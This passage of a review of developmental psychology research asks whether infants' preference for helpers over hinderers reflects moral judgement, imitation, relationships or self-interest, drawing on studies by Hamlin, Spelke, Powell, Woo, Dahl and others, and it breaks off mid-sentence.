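If infants judge helpers by their goals, the helper's knowledge should matter, since an agent that doesn't know what the protagonist wants can only help by luck. Hamlin, Ullman and colleagues (2013), in *The mentalistic basis of core social cognition*, tested this on 90 10-month-old infants. The protagonist was a lion puppet behind a wall with two openings. A toy duck lay in front of one and a flower in front of the other. The lion looked at both objects and then took one, say, the duck. It took the same object four times, although the objects changed places in between.

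The experimenters then blocked both openings with doors, and the lion jumped up and down behind the wall, unable to get over. Two elephants took turns lifting a door for it. One elephant always opened the door to the duck and the other the door to the flower, and each time the lion went through and took what was there.

Thirty infants saw the lion choose the duck over the flower while the elephants were on stage, and 24 of them reached for the elephant that later gave the lion access to the duck. Another 30 saw the lion make the same choices while the elephants were offstage, and only 14 reached for that elephant. The last 30 saw the elephants watch the lion take the duck when there was no flower, so the lion had not shown a preference. Again, 14 reached for the elephant that gave access to the duck.

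The elephants lifted the doors in the same way in all three groups, so infants could not have based their choice on the movement. A simple link between the lion and the duck does not explain the result either, because all 90 infants had seen the lion take the duck four times.

In the model that Hamlin and colleagues used, a helpful elephant has the lion's goal as its own, a hindering one aims for the opposite, and a neutral one picks a goal at random. The elephants do not weigh the lion's utility against their own costs. Each elephant works out the lion's preference as the infant does, but only from what it has seen. An elephant that saw nothing doesn't know whether the lion wants the duck or the flower, so it is equally likely to open the duck's door whether it means to help or to hinder. The infant therefore learns nothing about the elephant's intentions from its choice.

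Hamlin and colleagues used this model to predict that about 75% of infants in the first group would choose the elephant that opened the way to the duck, and 50% in each of the other two groups. The observed figures were 80%, 47% and 47%. A simpler model, in which infants assume that everyone knows what they know, also predicts 75% for the group in which the elephants had been offstage. The choices of the 30 infants in that group are about 200 times more probable if the true rate is 50% than if it is 75%.

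To predict choices from beliefs, however, Hamlin and colleagues had to assume that infants prefer whichever elephant seems more helpful. The model therefore explains how infants might work out who is helping, but not why they like helpers. The elephants' knowledge is also only one possible explanation for the difference between the groups. Elephants that arrived late were less familiar, so infants may have paid less attention to what they did, although looking times during the shows did not differ between the groups.

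### Three concepts of helping

Infants could recognise many cases of help without representing utilities. Schlingloff-Nemecz, Tatone and Csibra (2023), in *The Representation of Third-Party Helping Interactions in Infancy*, describe three concepts that infants might use. Suppose a lion cannot open a box with a toy inside, and a dog opens it. Adults would say that the dog made it easier for the lion to get the toy, which is the idea in Ullman's formula. Infants might instead think that the dog made it possible for the lion to get the toy, or that the dog and the lion were getting it together.

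| Concept | What the infant must be able to do | What the infant should then do |
|---|---|---|
| Raising utility | Compare amounts of cost and reward, and understand that one agent's goal can depend on another's | Tell greater help from lesser help, and expect no help where it would save the protagonist no effort |
| Enabling | Compare success with failure, and understand that one agent's goal can depend on another's | Fail to recognise help when the protagonist could have managed alone |
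| Joint action | Recognise that agents are coordinating, and judge their combined effort | Show no surprise if the helper takes the toy, and like the helper and the protagonist equally |

Judging whether the dog raised the lion's utility is the most demanding step. To judge whether the dog reduced the lion's effort, an infant has to compare the effort the lion made with the effort it would have made alone. The infant also has to consider what the open box allows the lion to do, beyond the more obvious result that the box is open. Infants don't always consider how an action affects another agent. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues report that when infants see one agent take an object from another, they interpret the action as getting the object, without considering the agent who loses it.

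An infant with the enabling concept still has to relate the dog's goal to the lion's, but doesn't need to measure anything, because the lion either gets the toy or doesn't. Most infant experiments can't distinguish this concept from the concept of raising utility, because the protagonist tries and fails before anyone helps. The lion in the 2013 experiment could not get over the wall, so infants who understood only enabling could have made the same choices. A better test would show a protagonist that can reach its goal alone and two helpers that save it different amounts of effort.

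Infants using the joint action concept would see the dog and the lion as partners with a single goal. They would look for signs of cooperation, such as eye contact or both agents handling the same object, and might miss help that came from a distance. They should also accept an agent that makes its partner's work harder if the pair's total effort goes down.

The ball scene is a difficult case for all three concepts. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues leave it out of their analysis because infants tend to treat handing over an object as friendly, whether or not the recipient wanted it. The preference for helpers has held up best in this scene, but here it may reflect how infants see giving more than how they see help with a goal.

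Spelke and Lindsey Powell once argued that infants like helpers because helpers imitate the protagonist. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues object that infants also prefer helpers whose movements are very different from the protagonist's, and Powell has since changed her mind. In 2022 she proposed an "adopted utility calculus", in which infants understand that one agent can take on another's utility as its own (a positive r in Ullman's formula). Infants would then understand a helper using the same calculus they use for an agent pursuing its own goals, and would not need a separate concept of helping. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues consider this possible, but say that nobody has conclusively shown that infants have a utility-based concept.

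Hindering may not be the simple opposite of helping either. A negative r means that the hinderer wants the protagonist to do badly, out of spite. But an infant could suppose that the hinderer wanted the toy for itself, or the box shut, and that the protagonist's failure was a side effect. According to Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues, nobody has tested which explanation infants believe. They doubt that infants would assume spite by default, because making a sacrifice to help someone may gain an agent a cooperative partner, a benefit that hindering doesn't bring.

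Reaching is a poor way to settle these questions, because infants who don't choose the helper may not have recognized the helping or may not have cared about it. Preferring the helper also requires infants to infer its character from how it treats one protagonist, a step that the models leave out. r may describe that relationship instead of the helper's character. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues cite several studies in which infants did not expect an agent to treat a newcomer as it had treated someone else.

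### Relationships and the origin of priors

Recent models of adult judgement represent relationships directly. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, start from the observation that two people may care a great deal about each other's success and still be on formal terms, as colleagues often are. A single weight like r cannot capture this. They therefore add a social cost to the physical one:

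Cost = effort + discomfort

The more an action exposes people to each other, the more uncomfortable it is, though intimacy reduces the discomfort. When two people bite from the same burrito, an observer might infer that they are close, that they are very hungry, or that there is no knife nearby. Each explanation makes the others less necessary, so sharing the burrito is weaker evidence of intimacy if the pair badly wanted the food.

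Chen and colleagues tested the model in six preregistered experiments, in which 1,554 people read short stories and judged what the characters wanted, how close their relationships were and what obstacles they faced. The model's predictions correlated with the average judgements at about 0.99. A standard inverse planning model without relationships could not reproduce how intimacy changed these judgements. A model that treated risky contact as a direct sign of intimacy did not capture the influence of hunger and effort.

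Chen and colleagues also extended inverse planning beyond mazes. An observer has to consider what else the characters could have done, and earlier researchers usually supplied these alternatives by hand. Chen and colleagues had a language model generate them and rate each one for effort, risk and how well it satisfied the characters' desires. But they didn't test helping or hindering in any of their stories, and they treated each pair of characters as a single planner with shared goals, which is closer to joint action than to one agent assisting another.

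Chen and colleagues built into the model a fixed understanding that intimacy makes exposure less uncomfortable. The model would fit adults' answers equally well whether people are born with that understanding or learn it by watching who shares food with whom.

The priors in the models of helping were likewise the modellers' starting assumptions, not measurements of what babies believe at birth. Ullman and colleagues gave every goal an equal prior, and Hamlin and colleagues gave the elephants a prior that favoured neither helping nor hindering. By 10 months an infant has watched people for most of its waking life, and whatever it brings to the laboratory could be inherited, learned or a mixture. To find out which, researchers would have to compare infants whose experience differs, or test them before they have had much experience.

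## The claim of an innate moral core, and the social reading without moral content

To recognise helping, an infant needs some starting assumptions about agents. Nativists hold that evolution supplied these assumptions, but they disagree about whether any of them are moral. Hamlin, Bloom and the developmental psychologist Renée Baillargeon think some are. Spelke, who developed the theory of core knowledge, thinks young infants understand agents and social beings without having any moral concepts.

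### What each nativist takes to be innate

Hamlin made the boldest claim, arguing in *Moral judgment and action in preverbal infants and toddlers* that some aspects of morality emerge without specific experience. Infants would not need to have been helped or harmed in particular ways, to have seen others treated in those ways, or to have been told which acts are right. This moral core would stay much the same throughout life and limit how later experience could shape a person's morality.

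Hamlin derived the contents of the core from what cooperation requires. Members of a group have to care about others and help them at some cost, recognise and dislike those who don't cooperate, and punish them or support their punishment. She saw early signs of all these tendencies. Newborns react to others' suffering, and infants choose helpers. Toddlers under 2 take things away from a puppet that hindered someone, and 5-month-olds prefer a character that harms a hinderer to one that helps it. Most of the 5-month-olds were first-born, so Hamlin presumed that many had never seen a punishment. She also offered the less moral explanation that infants like the enemies of characters they dislike. Infants of 9 and 14 months even prefer a character that hinders a puppet whose taste in food differs from their own, which looks more like taking sides than justice.

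Nine years later, the title of Woo, Tan and Hamlin's review called the moral core "early-emerging" instead of "innate". Woo and colleagues describe it as a set of abilities that do not rely "wholly on socialization and learning". An ability that infants partly learn would fit this description. They think the preferences of 3-month-olds make it less likely, but not impossible, that experience alone is responsible. They also want researchers to measure how often young infants are helped or hindered, or see this happen to others, because infants with different experiences should respond differently if the preference comes from experience. The newer claim is easier to defend but rules out less, since most learning theorists accept that infants are born with some means of learning.

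Wynn and Bloom, Hamlin's co-authors on the hill study, think babies have a rudimentary moral sense. In his book *Just Babies* (2013), Bloom says this sense includes compassion, some ability to tell kind acts from cruel ones, and simple forms of fairness and justice. But he thinks this natural goodness extends mainly to the people around us, and that babies are by nature indifferent or even hostile to strangers. He attributes impartial principles, which protect strangers as much as family, to culture and reason.

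Baillargeon, at the University of Illinois, proposes a set of abstract principles, which she and her colleagues model on infants' understanding of physical events. They think this understanding begins with an innate framework that includes principles such as persistence, the idea that objects go on existing as they are. *Psychological and sociomoral reasoning in infancy* (Baillargeon, Scott and colleagues, 2015) describes a principle of rationality for agents, who should act efficiently, normally and consistently with their mental states. Other principles concern how agents should treat each other, and her group has since listed four: fairness, avoiding harm, supporting one's own group, and authority.

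Baillargeon and colleagues give the example of a man who sees another man approaching with two heavy suitcases. If he offers to carry one, adults infer that the men know each other, and if he only watches, that they are strangers. Adults accept either response, but they would condemn him for tripping the other man, whether or not he knew him. If infants reason in this way, they should expect help within a group but not between strangers. In one study that Woo and colleagues review, 17-month-olds expected two agents to help each other if both had said they were "a bem", but not if they belonged to different groups. This could explain why infants who watch unfamiliar puppets seem to expect neither helping nor hindering.

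Baillargeon mostly tests what infants expect agents to do, whereas Hamlin tests which agents they like. An infant could expect members of a group to help each other, much as it expects a dropped ball to fall, and have no feelings about an agent that doesn't help. The two measures give different results for fairness. Infants as young as 4 months look longer when someone divides things unequally, but in a 2011 study by Geraci and Surian, 16-month-olds preferred the fair distributor and 10-month-olds did not.

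### Spelke's two systems

Spelke believes that much knowledge is innate, but none of the six core systems she describes in *What Babies Know* (2022) has moral content. These systems are for objects, number, places, forms, agents and social beings. They evolved long ago, work automatically and stay the same through development.

The agent system represents what an agent is trying to do in the physical world, such as reach a toy or climb a hill. The system for social beings represents who is engaged with whom, including with the infant, but not the mental states behind that engagement. To understand helping, an infant has to combine the two and see that one being's goal is about another's goal, which Spelke calls a social goal. She argues that core systems compete for attention and cannot be combined until language begins to connect them, at about 10 months.

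A 6-month-old watching the hill scene could therefore see that the climber is trying to reach the top and, separately, that the helper is engaged with the climber, but could not think that the helper wants the climber to get there. If infants this age prefer the helper, the preference must have another source, and Spelke suggests imitation.

### Judging by intention

Hamlin's best evidence against this view comes from studies of failed attempts. If infants like helpers only for the results they bring about, they should not prefer a helper who fails. Hamlin (2013) tested this with the box scene. One character tried to help the protagonist open the box, which stayed shut. Another tried to stop the protagonist, who opened the box anyway. Eight-month-olds preferred the failed helper, although the protagonist had done better with the failed hinderer. Five-month-olds showed no preference in this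 or any other comparison that involved a failed attempt.

Neither group judged by outcome alone, since infants who did so would have chosen the failed hinderer. But 5-month-olds had preferred the successful helper in the 2011 box scene. Perhaps they need intention and outcome to agree, or couldn't follow a more complicated show. Imitation could still account for the 8-month-olds' preference, because a helper that pulls at the lid alongside the protagonist moves as the protagonist does, whether or not the lid opens.

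Infants also find it hard to disregard failure when working out whom someone else will prefer. *The Development of Infants' Sensitivity to Behavioral Intentions when Inferring Others' Social Preferences* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2015) showed 12-month-olds an animated hill scene in which the climber then approached the helper or the hinderer. After successful help, infants looked for an average of 26.7 seconds when the climber approached the hinderer and 11.0 seconds when it approached the helper. When the helper had tried to push the climber up but both had slid to the bottom, the times were 11.8 and 15.5 seconds, not a reliable difference. Sixteen-month-olds did expect the climber to approach the failed helper. So did 12-month-olds in another experiment, in which they could not tell how the attempts had ended.

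Each of those averages comes from only eight infants. Lee and colleagues suggest that predicting someone else's preference is harder than forming one's own, which would explain why 12-month-olds failed where Hamlin's 8-month-olds had succeeded. But a visible failure evidently mattered to the older infants.

Experimenters can rule out differences in movement as an explanation by having both characters do the same thing with different knowledge, as with the elephants that had or had not seen which toy the lion wanted. Later studies extended this work to accidents and false beliefs. In *Social Evaluation of Intentional, Truly Accidental, and Negligently Accidental Helpers and Harmers* (2017), Woo, Steckler and colleagues report that 10-month-olds took intention into account when characters helped or harmed by accident, but not when the accident was due to negligence. Adults also blame people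 for carelessness, so the infants may have been judging as adults do, or they may only have found the negligent accidents harder to follow.

False beliefs provide a more demanding test. Suppose an agent sees a toy go into one box and leaves, and someone then moves the toy to another box. If the agent returns and opens the first box for a protagonist who wants the toy, it is trying to help but fails. Another agent might open the second box without knowing that the toy is there, and so help without meaning to. *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (Woo and Spelke, 2022) reports three experiments in which 15-month-olds judged such agents by their intentions. Hamlin reports that Woo and Spelke have also found this at 8 months, when infants preferred an agent that wrongly believed it was helping over one that helped unknowingly. Neither movement nor outcome easily explains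 that choice. But other laboratories have often failed to replicate earlier evidence that infants understand false beliefs, so the result at 8 months needs independent confirmation.

Young children commonly say that accidental harm is as bad as deliberate harm, which is odd if infants judge by intention. Woo and colleagues offer several explanations. Stories may demand more of a child than puppet shows, and the accidents in them may look careless. Experimenters also ask older children what is naughty or deserves punishment, whereas infants choose whom to approach, and young children pay more attention to intentions when asked whom to invite to a party. This last explanation fits both sets of results, but it weakens the claim of a moral core because it suggests that the infant tasks measure whom a child wants to be with rather than what the child thinks is wrong.

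Simpler tasks show some continuity between infancy and early childhood. Children aged 3 to 5 who watched the ball and box shows said that the helpers were nicer and that the hinderers should be punished. In a long-term study that Woo and colleagues cite, caregivers reported fewer callous and unemotional traits in 4-year-olds who, as infants, had been more likely to prefer prosocial characters.

### Imitation without help

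In all three of the original scenes, the helper moves much as the protagonist has just done, going up the hill, tossing the ball or pulling up on the lid. Powell and Spelke (2018), in *Third-Party Preferences for Imitators in Preverbal Infants*, therefore asked whether infants would like a character that imitated someone without helping. Their explanation is based on alignment, meaning that an imitator matches its behaviour to a partner's.

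In the first experiments, infants of 4 to 5.5 months watched animations in which a central character jumped three times and made a sound. One of two side characters then jumped and made the same sound, while the other made a different sound on its turn. In a preference test, 24 infants looked at the imitator for 6.7 seconds and at the other character for 4.4. An earlier group of 48 had also looked longer at the imitator when the side characters approached the central one between the imitation and the test, but not when the central character approached them instead.

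Powell and Spelke tested whether infants liked the imitator's sound just because they had heard it more often. They reversed the roles, so that the side characters acted first and the central character copied one of them. The 72 infants in this experiment looked equally long at the character that was copied and the one that was not. Hearing a sound more often was therefore not enough to make infants prefer the character that made it.

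The last experiment tested 16 infants of about 12 months, again using the hill. The climber tried and failed to get up the steep slope. One character landed in front of it and copied its attempts, reaching the upper platform on the second try. The other started at the top and moved down and back up twice. Neither affected the climber's progress, yet 13 of the 16 infants reached for the imitator. If the infants had chosen at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time.

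Powell and Spelke conclude that imitation can produce a preference even when no one helps, but they allow that infants may also have a real preference for helpers. They suggest that imitation is a useful sign that someone can attend to others and coordinate with them, so infants who like imitators would often end up near helpful people before they could understand help. Their earlier paper, *Human infants' understanding of social imitation* (2017), reported that infants of 4 and 5 months expect imitators to approach those they have copied. That evidence is less clear, because the direction of the infants' looking changed with their age and the complexity of the display.

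Benton and Lapan also start from the helper's movement with the protagonist, but they propose that infants learn which movements matter. Unlike Powell in her later adopted-utility proposal, Spelke holds that infants need only see that an imitator and its partner are engaged with each other.

### Helpers that do not move like the protagonist

Imitation cannot explain every preference. In one study, 6-month-olds saw an aggressor hit a victim while one bystander moved in between them and another moved elsewhere. Infants reached for the bystander that had stepped in, although it had neither copied the victim nor moved along with it. In another study, 10-month-olds saw one person comfort a human and kick a backpack, and another kick the human and comfort the backpack. They preferred to take toys from the person who had comforted the human. Both people had comforted and kicked, so infants had to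 notice who or what received each action.

Hamlin also points to experiments that set helping against imitation. In a 2007 study and a later one by Chae and Song, infants preferred the helper to a character that went up the hill in the same way as the climber but independently of it. Spelke could reply that a character climbing on its own does not look like an imitator. Powell and Spelke have preliminary evidence that infants' liking for imitators depends on whether the imitator could perceive what it copied. Woo and Spelke's (2023) box experiments with 8-month-olds are harder to dismiss, because in one of them infants looked longer at the rabbit that helped the bear, even though the other rabbit's action was more like the bear's own.

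Some of this evidence is consistent with Spelke's broader idea that infants notice engagement. A bystander that steps into a fight is more engaged with the victim than one that goes elsewhere. But someone who kicks a person is also engaged with that person. To explain why infants avoid the kicker, the system for social beings would have to distinguish friendly from hostile engagement, and a system that did so would already be close to evaluating how agents treat each other.

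### The age of the infants

The results that are hardest to explain by movement mostly come from infants of 8 months or older. In several cases, researchers also tested younger infants and found no effect. The table shows studies in which intentions conflicted with outcomes or were the only difference between the agents.

| Age | Agents the infants compared | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | One tried to share equally and one unequally, and both failed | The one that tried to share equally |
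| 5 months | A failed helper and a failed hinderer | None |
| 6 months | One tried to prevent harm, and one prevented it by chance | None |
| 8 months | A failed helper and a failed hinderer | The failed helper |
| 8 months | One wrongly believed it was helping, and one helped without believing so | The one that believed it was helping |
| 9 months | One tried to share equally and one unequally, and both failed | The one that tried to share equally |
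| 10 months | One tried to prevent harm, and one prevented it by chance | The one that tried |

The 4-month result that Geraci and Surian reported in 2023 is the exception. It is hard to reconcile with their finding that 10-month-olds showed no preference for an agent that succeeded in sharing equally. Infants might lose an early ability and regain it, or the shows might differ in some way that matters, but the study needs replication before it can support a strong conclusion.

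By 8 months, an infant could have learned from watching people fail and try again that people who try to do something usually want it done. Infants who show preferences at 3 months have had less time to learn, but the evidence for moral content is weaker at that age because the helper in the hill scene also moves like the climber. Nativists can answer that an innate ability may take months to mature, or that younger infants lack the memory to follow a failed attempt. Both explanations are possible, but under either one the later results would not be evidence that the ability is unlearned.

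The results at 8 months matter more for Spelke's timetable. If infants can represent what a helper is trying to do for someone else, they have the concept of a social goal before the age when Spelke thinks language makes it possible. Hamlin draws this conclusion in her reply to *What Babies Know*. She may be right about the timing, but infants could have learned to combine the two systems by some means other than language.

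The handbook chapter *Moral Babies?* (2025) supports Hamlin's position. Its summary calls the evidence for early moral distinctions "highly compelling" and notes that many findings come from infants of 8 to 12 months and some from those as young as 3 months. But it leaves open how consistent the findings are across experimenters and populations, how far early learning guides them, and whether the norms are moral or only social expectations.

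### A good character or a friend

Researchers can separate a moral reading from a purely social one by testing what infants expect the helper to do next. Infants should expect the helper to help others as well if they think it is good, but they have no reason to expect this if they think it is the protagonist's friend.

In *Helping and hindering guide infants' expectations about future behavior*, Pepe, Woo and colleagues (2025) tested what 104 infants aged 14 and 15 months expected of a helper and a hinderer. The helper helped a protagonist push a boulder up a hill, and the hinderer pushed the protagonist back down. Later, a wall blocked the way to a platform, and the two characters took turns pushing it aside. When this helped the same protagonist, infants looked longer if the hinderer moved the wall (20.9 seconds) than if the helper did (17.2 seconds), as if the hinderer's help surprised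 them. When it helped a newcomer, infants looked about equally long (19.4 and 19.6 seconds).

Pepe and colleagues conclude that infants inferred a relationship rather than a helpful character. Studies of imitation support this conclusion. Kudrnova, Spelke and Thomas tested what infants expect of imitators, as did Pepe and Powell (2025) in *Infants' Expectations for Helping in Imitators*. Pepe and colleagues summarise the findings as showing that infants expect an imitator to support the individual it copied but not a stranger. The infants in the boulder study had seen each character treat only one individual, so even an observer with a concept of good character could reasonably have inferred a relationship. In other studies, infants of 14 months and older did expect an agent that had behaved badly towards one individual to behave badly towards a new one. Infants may infer character more readily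 from bad conduct than from good.

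## Whether infants' preference is moral or self-interested

The reaching test does not distinguish a moral preference from a self-interested one, because both lead a baby to choose the helper. The baby may judge the helper to be good, or may expect it to be useful, since someone who opens a box for a stranger may open one for the baby too.

An infant's preference for helpers can be self-interested without a selfish motive. The infant might expect to get something from the helper, or it might like helpers without expecting anything, because that liking guided earlier generations of infants towards good partners. Infants could enjoy helpers the way people enjoy sweet food, without thinking about the energy it provides.

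People disagree about what makes a judgement moral, but the debate over infants mostly turns on three features:

- A moral judgement is impartial. The same act gets the same verdict whoever does it and whoever it affects.
- It does not depend on what the person judging stands to gain.
- It treats some acts as required or forbidden, not just as more or less appealing.

### Helping a puppet with the wrong tastes

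If infants judge helping impartially, they should like a helper even when they do not like the character it helps. Hamlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2013), in *Not Like Me = Bad*, tested this with 9- and 14-month-old infants. Each infant first chose between graham crackers and green beans. Two rabbit puppets then tasted both foods. One liked the food the infant had chosen and said "yuck" to the other food, and the second had the opposite tastes. One of the rabbits then became the protagonist in the ball scene, with two dog puppets as the helper and the hinderer.

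When the rabbit shared the infant's taste, 12 of 16 nine-month-olds and all eight 14-month-olds reached for the helper. When the rabbit had the opposite taste, 13 of 16 nine-month-olds and all eight 14-month-olds reached for the hinderer.

The dogs behaved identically in both conditions, so infants could not have been choosing by movement alone. The reversal also bears on the concern that infants watching the ball scene may see handing over an object as friendly whatever the recipient wants. If they just liked givers, they would have chosen the dog that returned the ball, whichever rabbit received it.

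In a second experiment, infants chose between one of the dogs and a neutral puppet. After seeing the rabbit whose taste was opposite to their own, 15 of 16 infants aged 14 months preferred the hinderer to the neutral puppet, and 13 of 16 preferred the neutral puppet to the helper. They apparently liked the hinderer and disliked the helper. Only half of the 9-month-olds' choices went the expected way, so the evidence for that age group comes from the first experiment. Hamlin and her colleagues also excluded 28 of the older infants from the second experiment, ten of them because they would not choose a puppet.

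Adults can approve of some harm and still be impartial, as when a thief is punished, but liking green beans is not wrongdoing that deserves punishment. Hamlin and her colleagues suggest that infants may feel pleasure when something bad happens to a character they dislike, or may treat the enemy of their enemy as a friend. Under either explanation, infants' evaluation of an act depends on whom it affects. The researchers concluded that infants do not see acts as inherently good or bad, because infants chose helpers and hinderers equally often across the two experiments.

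Woo and colleagues review other studies that support the same conclusion. White 15-month-olds preferred a person who shared fairly to one who shared unfairly when both were White, but had no preference when the fair person was Asian and the unfair one White. They preferred the fair person more strongly when unfairness would have given the Asian recipient the larger share. Infants aged 6 to 12 months expected speakers of their own language to help others, but had no such expectation of foreign-language speakers.

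The evidence therefore counts against infants being impartial, at least from early in the second year, but it does not show that they are selfish. A baby gains nothing when a dog steals a ball from a rabbit, unless the baby sees the dog as an ally.

### Turning down a larger offer

Infants' preference for those who behave well is weak evidence of anything beyond self-interest unless they will give something up to avoid a wrongdoer. Tasimi and Wynn (2016), in *Costly rejection of wrongdoers by infants and children*, gave infants and older children a choice between a smaller offer from a character that had behaved well and a larger offer from one that had behaved badly. Both age groups took the smaller offer unless the wrongdoer's was much larger.

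This rules out the idea that infants attend only to the immediate reward, and use the giver's character at most to break a tie. But giving up part of a reward is not the same as acting against one's own interests. Let s be the value of the smaller offer, L the value of the larger one, and d the extra value, to the infant, of dealing with the good character instead of the wrongdoer. The infant takes the smaller offer when:

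s + d > L

An infant that takes one treat from the good character instead of two from the wrongdoer must therefore put d at more than one treat. If it would accept ten treats from the wrongdoer rather than one from the good character, d is less than nine treats. We can set limits on d from these choices, but we cannot tell where it comes from. It could be a dislike of wrongdoing, but it could equally be fear that the wrongdoer will snatch the treats back, or the value of staying on good terms with someone helpful.

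The infants' acceptance of a large enough offer does not count against a moral reading either. Such an offer can also sway adults with sincere moral convictions, as well as anyone weighing a bad partner against a good deal. In a better test, both characters would leave for good before the infant took either plate of treats, so that neither could reward or harm it afterwards. If the infant still refused the larger plate, it would be harder to explain its choice as self-interest, provided that it understood that the characters were not coming back.

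### From helping someone else to helping the infant

An infant that reaches for the helper in the hope of being helped has to infer that an agent that helped the climber would help the infant too. That inference is sound if the agent helped because of a general disposition to help, but much weaker if it helped because of its relationship with the climber. For example, a woman who carries boxes into her friend's new flat may have no interest in carrying anyone else's.

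The boulder study by Pepe and colleagues supports the relationship explanation, since infants expected more of the helper than of the hinderer only when the original protagonist needed assistance. The results for the original protagonist and the newcomer differed significantly, so the contrast does not rest only on a null result with the newcomer. Simple learning about which characters move together is also unlikely to explain this, because the helper crossed the protagonist's path when it moved the wall, instead of moving along with the protagonist.

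Thomas, in *Cognitive Representations of Social Relationships and their Developmental Origins*, proposes that humans have core knowledge of social relationships and that infants' social understanding is based on it. In her account, infants sort relationships into kinds, such as those in which people share freely, one person ranks above another, or people keep things even. An infant who thinks in these terms would learn from the hill scene that the helper and the climber are close, but not how the helper treats babies who are watching.

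Supporters of the self-interested account could fill this gap by suggesting that infants might take the protagonist's side and treat its friends as their own. Infants' choices in the experiment with the two rabbits fit this idea, since they followed the infants' feelings about the protagonist. But in the usual scenes, infants know nothing about the protagonist, so they would have to side with a stranger by default. A connection through someone familiar would be more convincing. Pepe and colleagues describe an experiment in which infants saw their own parent imitate a puppet, and then seemed to expect the puppet to know their name. Researchers could use a parent as the protagonist to test whether infants expect more from an agent that has helped someone close to them.

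Another possibility is that infants are mainly avoiding the hinderer. The studies in which infants expected a badly behaved agent to mistreat others did not find that they expected a helpful or fair agent to treat others well. A baby might therefore expect harm from the hinderer without expecting help from the helper. This would fit the finding that 3-month-olds avoided the hinderer but did not favour the helper. It would not explain why older infants in the 2007 study chose the helper over a neutral character, and infants in the boulder study did not seem to hold the hinderer's past against it when it helped a newcomer.

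Pepe and colleagues also point out that infants could feel positively about what the helper did without expecting the helper to be nice in future. Their preference would then involve no selfish calculation, even if it evolved because it was useful.

The relationship reading also makes it harder to argue that infants judge the helper's character, but a moral judgement can be about an act instead. An adult can think that a shove was wrong without predicting whom the offender will shove next. To make that kind of judgement, an infant would need some idea that the act was wrong, and reaching for the other puppet is poor evidence of that.

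### Preferring one puppet and condemning the other

Audun Dahl, a developmental psychologist, has argued for years that researchers on infant morality leave their main terms undefined. In *A Developmental Perspective on the Origins of Morality in Infancy*, Dahl and Killen (2018) define morality as norms about how people ought to treat others, concerned with welfare, rights, fairness and justice. They argue that without a definition, nobody can tell whether two researchers disagree about babies or only about what a word means, but they do not insist that theirs is the only one possible.

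Their definition includes a test for children who can talk, in which an interviewer asks whether an act would still be wrong if a parent or teacher allowed it. Most children say that hurting someone would still be wrong but that a school could change its dress code. The test separates moral norms from conventions, regardless of whether the child likes the person who broke the rule.

Dahl and Killen argue that infants' choices between puppets show that they prefer one character to another, not that they consider either of them bad. Similarly, a child who takes a banana instead of an apple has not condemned the apple. Infants also prefer a neutral puppet to the hinderer, but this too shows only a relative preference. They prefer puppets that share their taste in food as well, which has nothing to do with welfare or rights. Even a general liking for helpers would not amount to a moral rule,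 because adults condemn people who help a thief.

Dahl and Killen also object to asking whether morality is innate or learned. They say the question makes little sense if an innate trait is one that develops without relevant experience, because almost any social contact is relevant. People feed and comfort infants from birth, and an infant that received no such care would not develop at all. They think children construct morality by interpreting and evaluating what happens between people, and sometimes by rejecting the norms around them. Nativists can answer that being fed is not evidence about how one stranger should treat another, but the objection about preferences is harder to answer.

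Some evidence comes closer to showing that infants understand norms. Woo and colleagues cite a study in which infants of 13 and 15 months expected someone who shared fairly to be praised and someone who shared unfairly to be told off. But infants could expect a scolding without thinking it deserved, and most have probably heard scolding by that age. Some nativists go further and propose a "universal moral grammar", an inborn system that would let children classify acts as permissible or prohibited by their outcomes and the intentions behind them. *Core Moral Concepts and the Sense of Fairness in Human Infants* presents an account compatible with that proposal, but says that extending it to infants' sense of fairness will take more theoretical work and ingenious methods.

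### When children start to judge acts

Dahl and Paulus (2019), in *From Interest to Obligation*, add that moral evaluations are "agent-neutral". Someone who thinks hindering is wrong should think so whether they are a bystander, the victim or the one tempted to do it. A baby watching from a parent's lap is only a bystander, so researchers have to look at how children behave to find out whether they apply the same standard to themselves. Dahl and Paulus divide the development of helping into four phases.

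| Phase | Approximate age | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in interacting with others | First year | Hands back an object, as in a game |
| Preference for completed goals | From about 12 months | Opens a cabinet so that an adult can put things inside (common at 18 months, rare at 14) |
| Concern for others' well-being | Late in the second year | Hugs someone who is upset, or alerts another person |
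| Norms about helping | Preschool years | Considers some help good or required, and some wrong |

Dahl and Paulus count only the last two phases as altruism. Children of about 18 months did not help a sad experimenter more than one with a neutral expression, and infants also behave helpfully towards inanimate agents. A child in the second phase may therefore want to see the action finished without caring whether anyone feels better. The same wish could explain why infants like the helper, which completes what the protagonist started. An infant could like helpers for this reason without expecting anything for itself or having any moral concern.

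Children can act in ways that don't match how they judge others. Dahl and Killen report that infants in their second year sometimes hit or kick people for no apparent reason and without any sign of anger. This is hard to reconcile with a belief that harm is wrong, although adults also do things they would condemn in others. Woo and colleagues, however, report that 16-month-olds who more strongly expected agents to help whoever needed it most were also more likely to help others themselves. The correlation might reflect a moral ability underlying both, or some children might be more advanced in social understanding generally.

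Children make clear verbal judgements only later. Dahl and Paulus note that when preschoolers judged the puppets in the ball and box shows, the 4- and 5-year-olds tended to call the helper nicer, but the 3-year-olds did not. Even the older children had to pick one puppet over the other, so their answers were also comparisons. Dahl and Paulus put the first moral reasoning about harm and theft at age 3 or 4.

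Ruffman and Kong (2026), in *A sociomoral quarrel*, place the first moral insight at about 18 to 24 months. They examined the main tasks that nativists rely on, including those on helpers and hinderers, fairness, aggression and hierarchy, and questioned both how well the results replicate and whether the tasks require any moral understanding. They found no clear evidence of an innate or early moral core. In their view, children have to recognise themselves and distinguish themselves from other people before they can understand that someone else is sad when they are not, and feel empathy for that person.

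This gives a reason for the date instead of just naming a later milestone. But it assumes that morality begins with empathy, and a nativist who thinks disliking a wrongdoer is enough will reject that. The argument also needs evidence that self-recognition comes first in individual children and that moral concern depends on it, because two abilities that appear at similar ages may be unrelated.

An experiment supports the idea that children are sensitive to harm by 18 months. In *18-month old humans discriminate moral violations from disobedient or unexpected events*, Kassecker and colleagues (2023) showed all the infants the same event, in which an actor tore up a picture with a tool. An earlier conversation differed between three groups. In one group, it established that the actor was using the wrong tool, which made the tearing a breach of convention. In another, it made the tearing harmful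 to someone, and in the third, the actor was doing nothing wrong.

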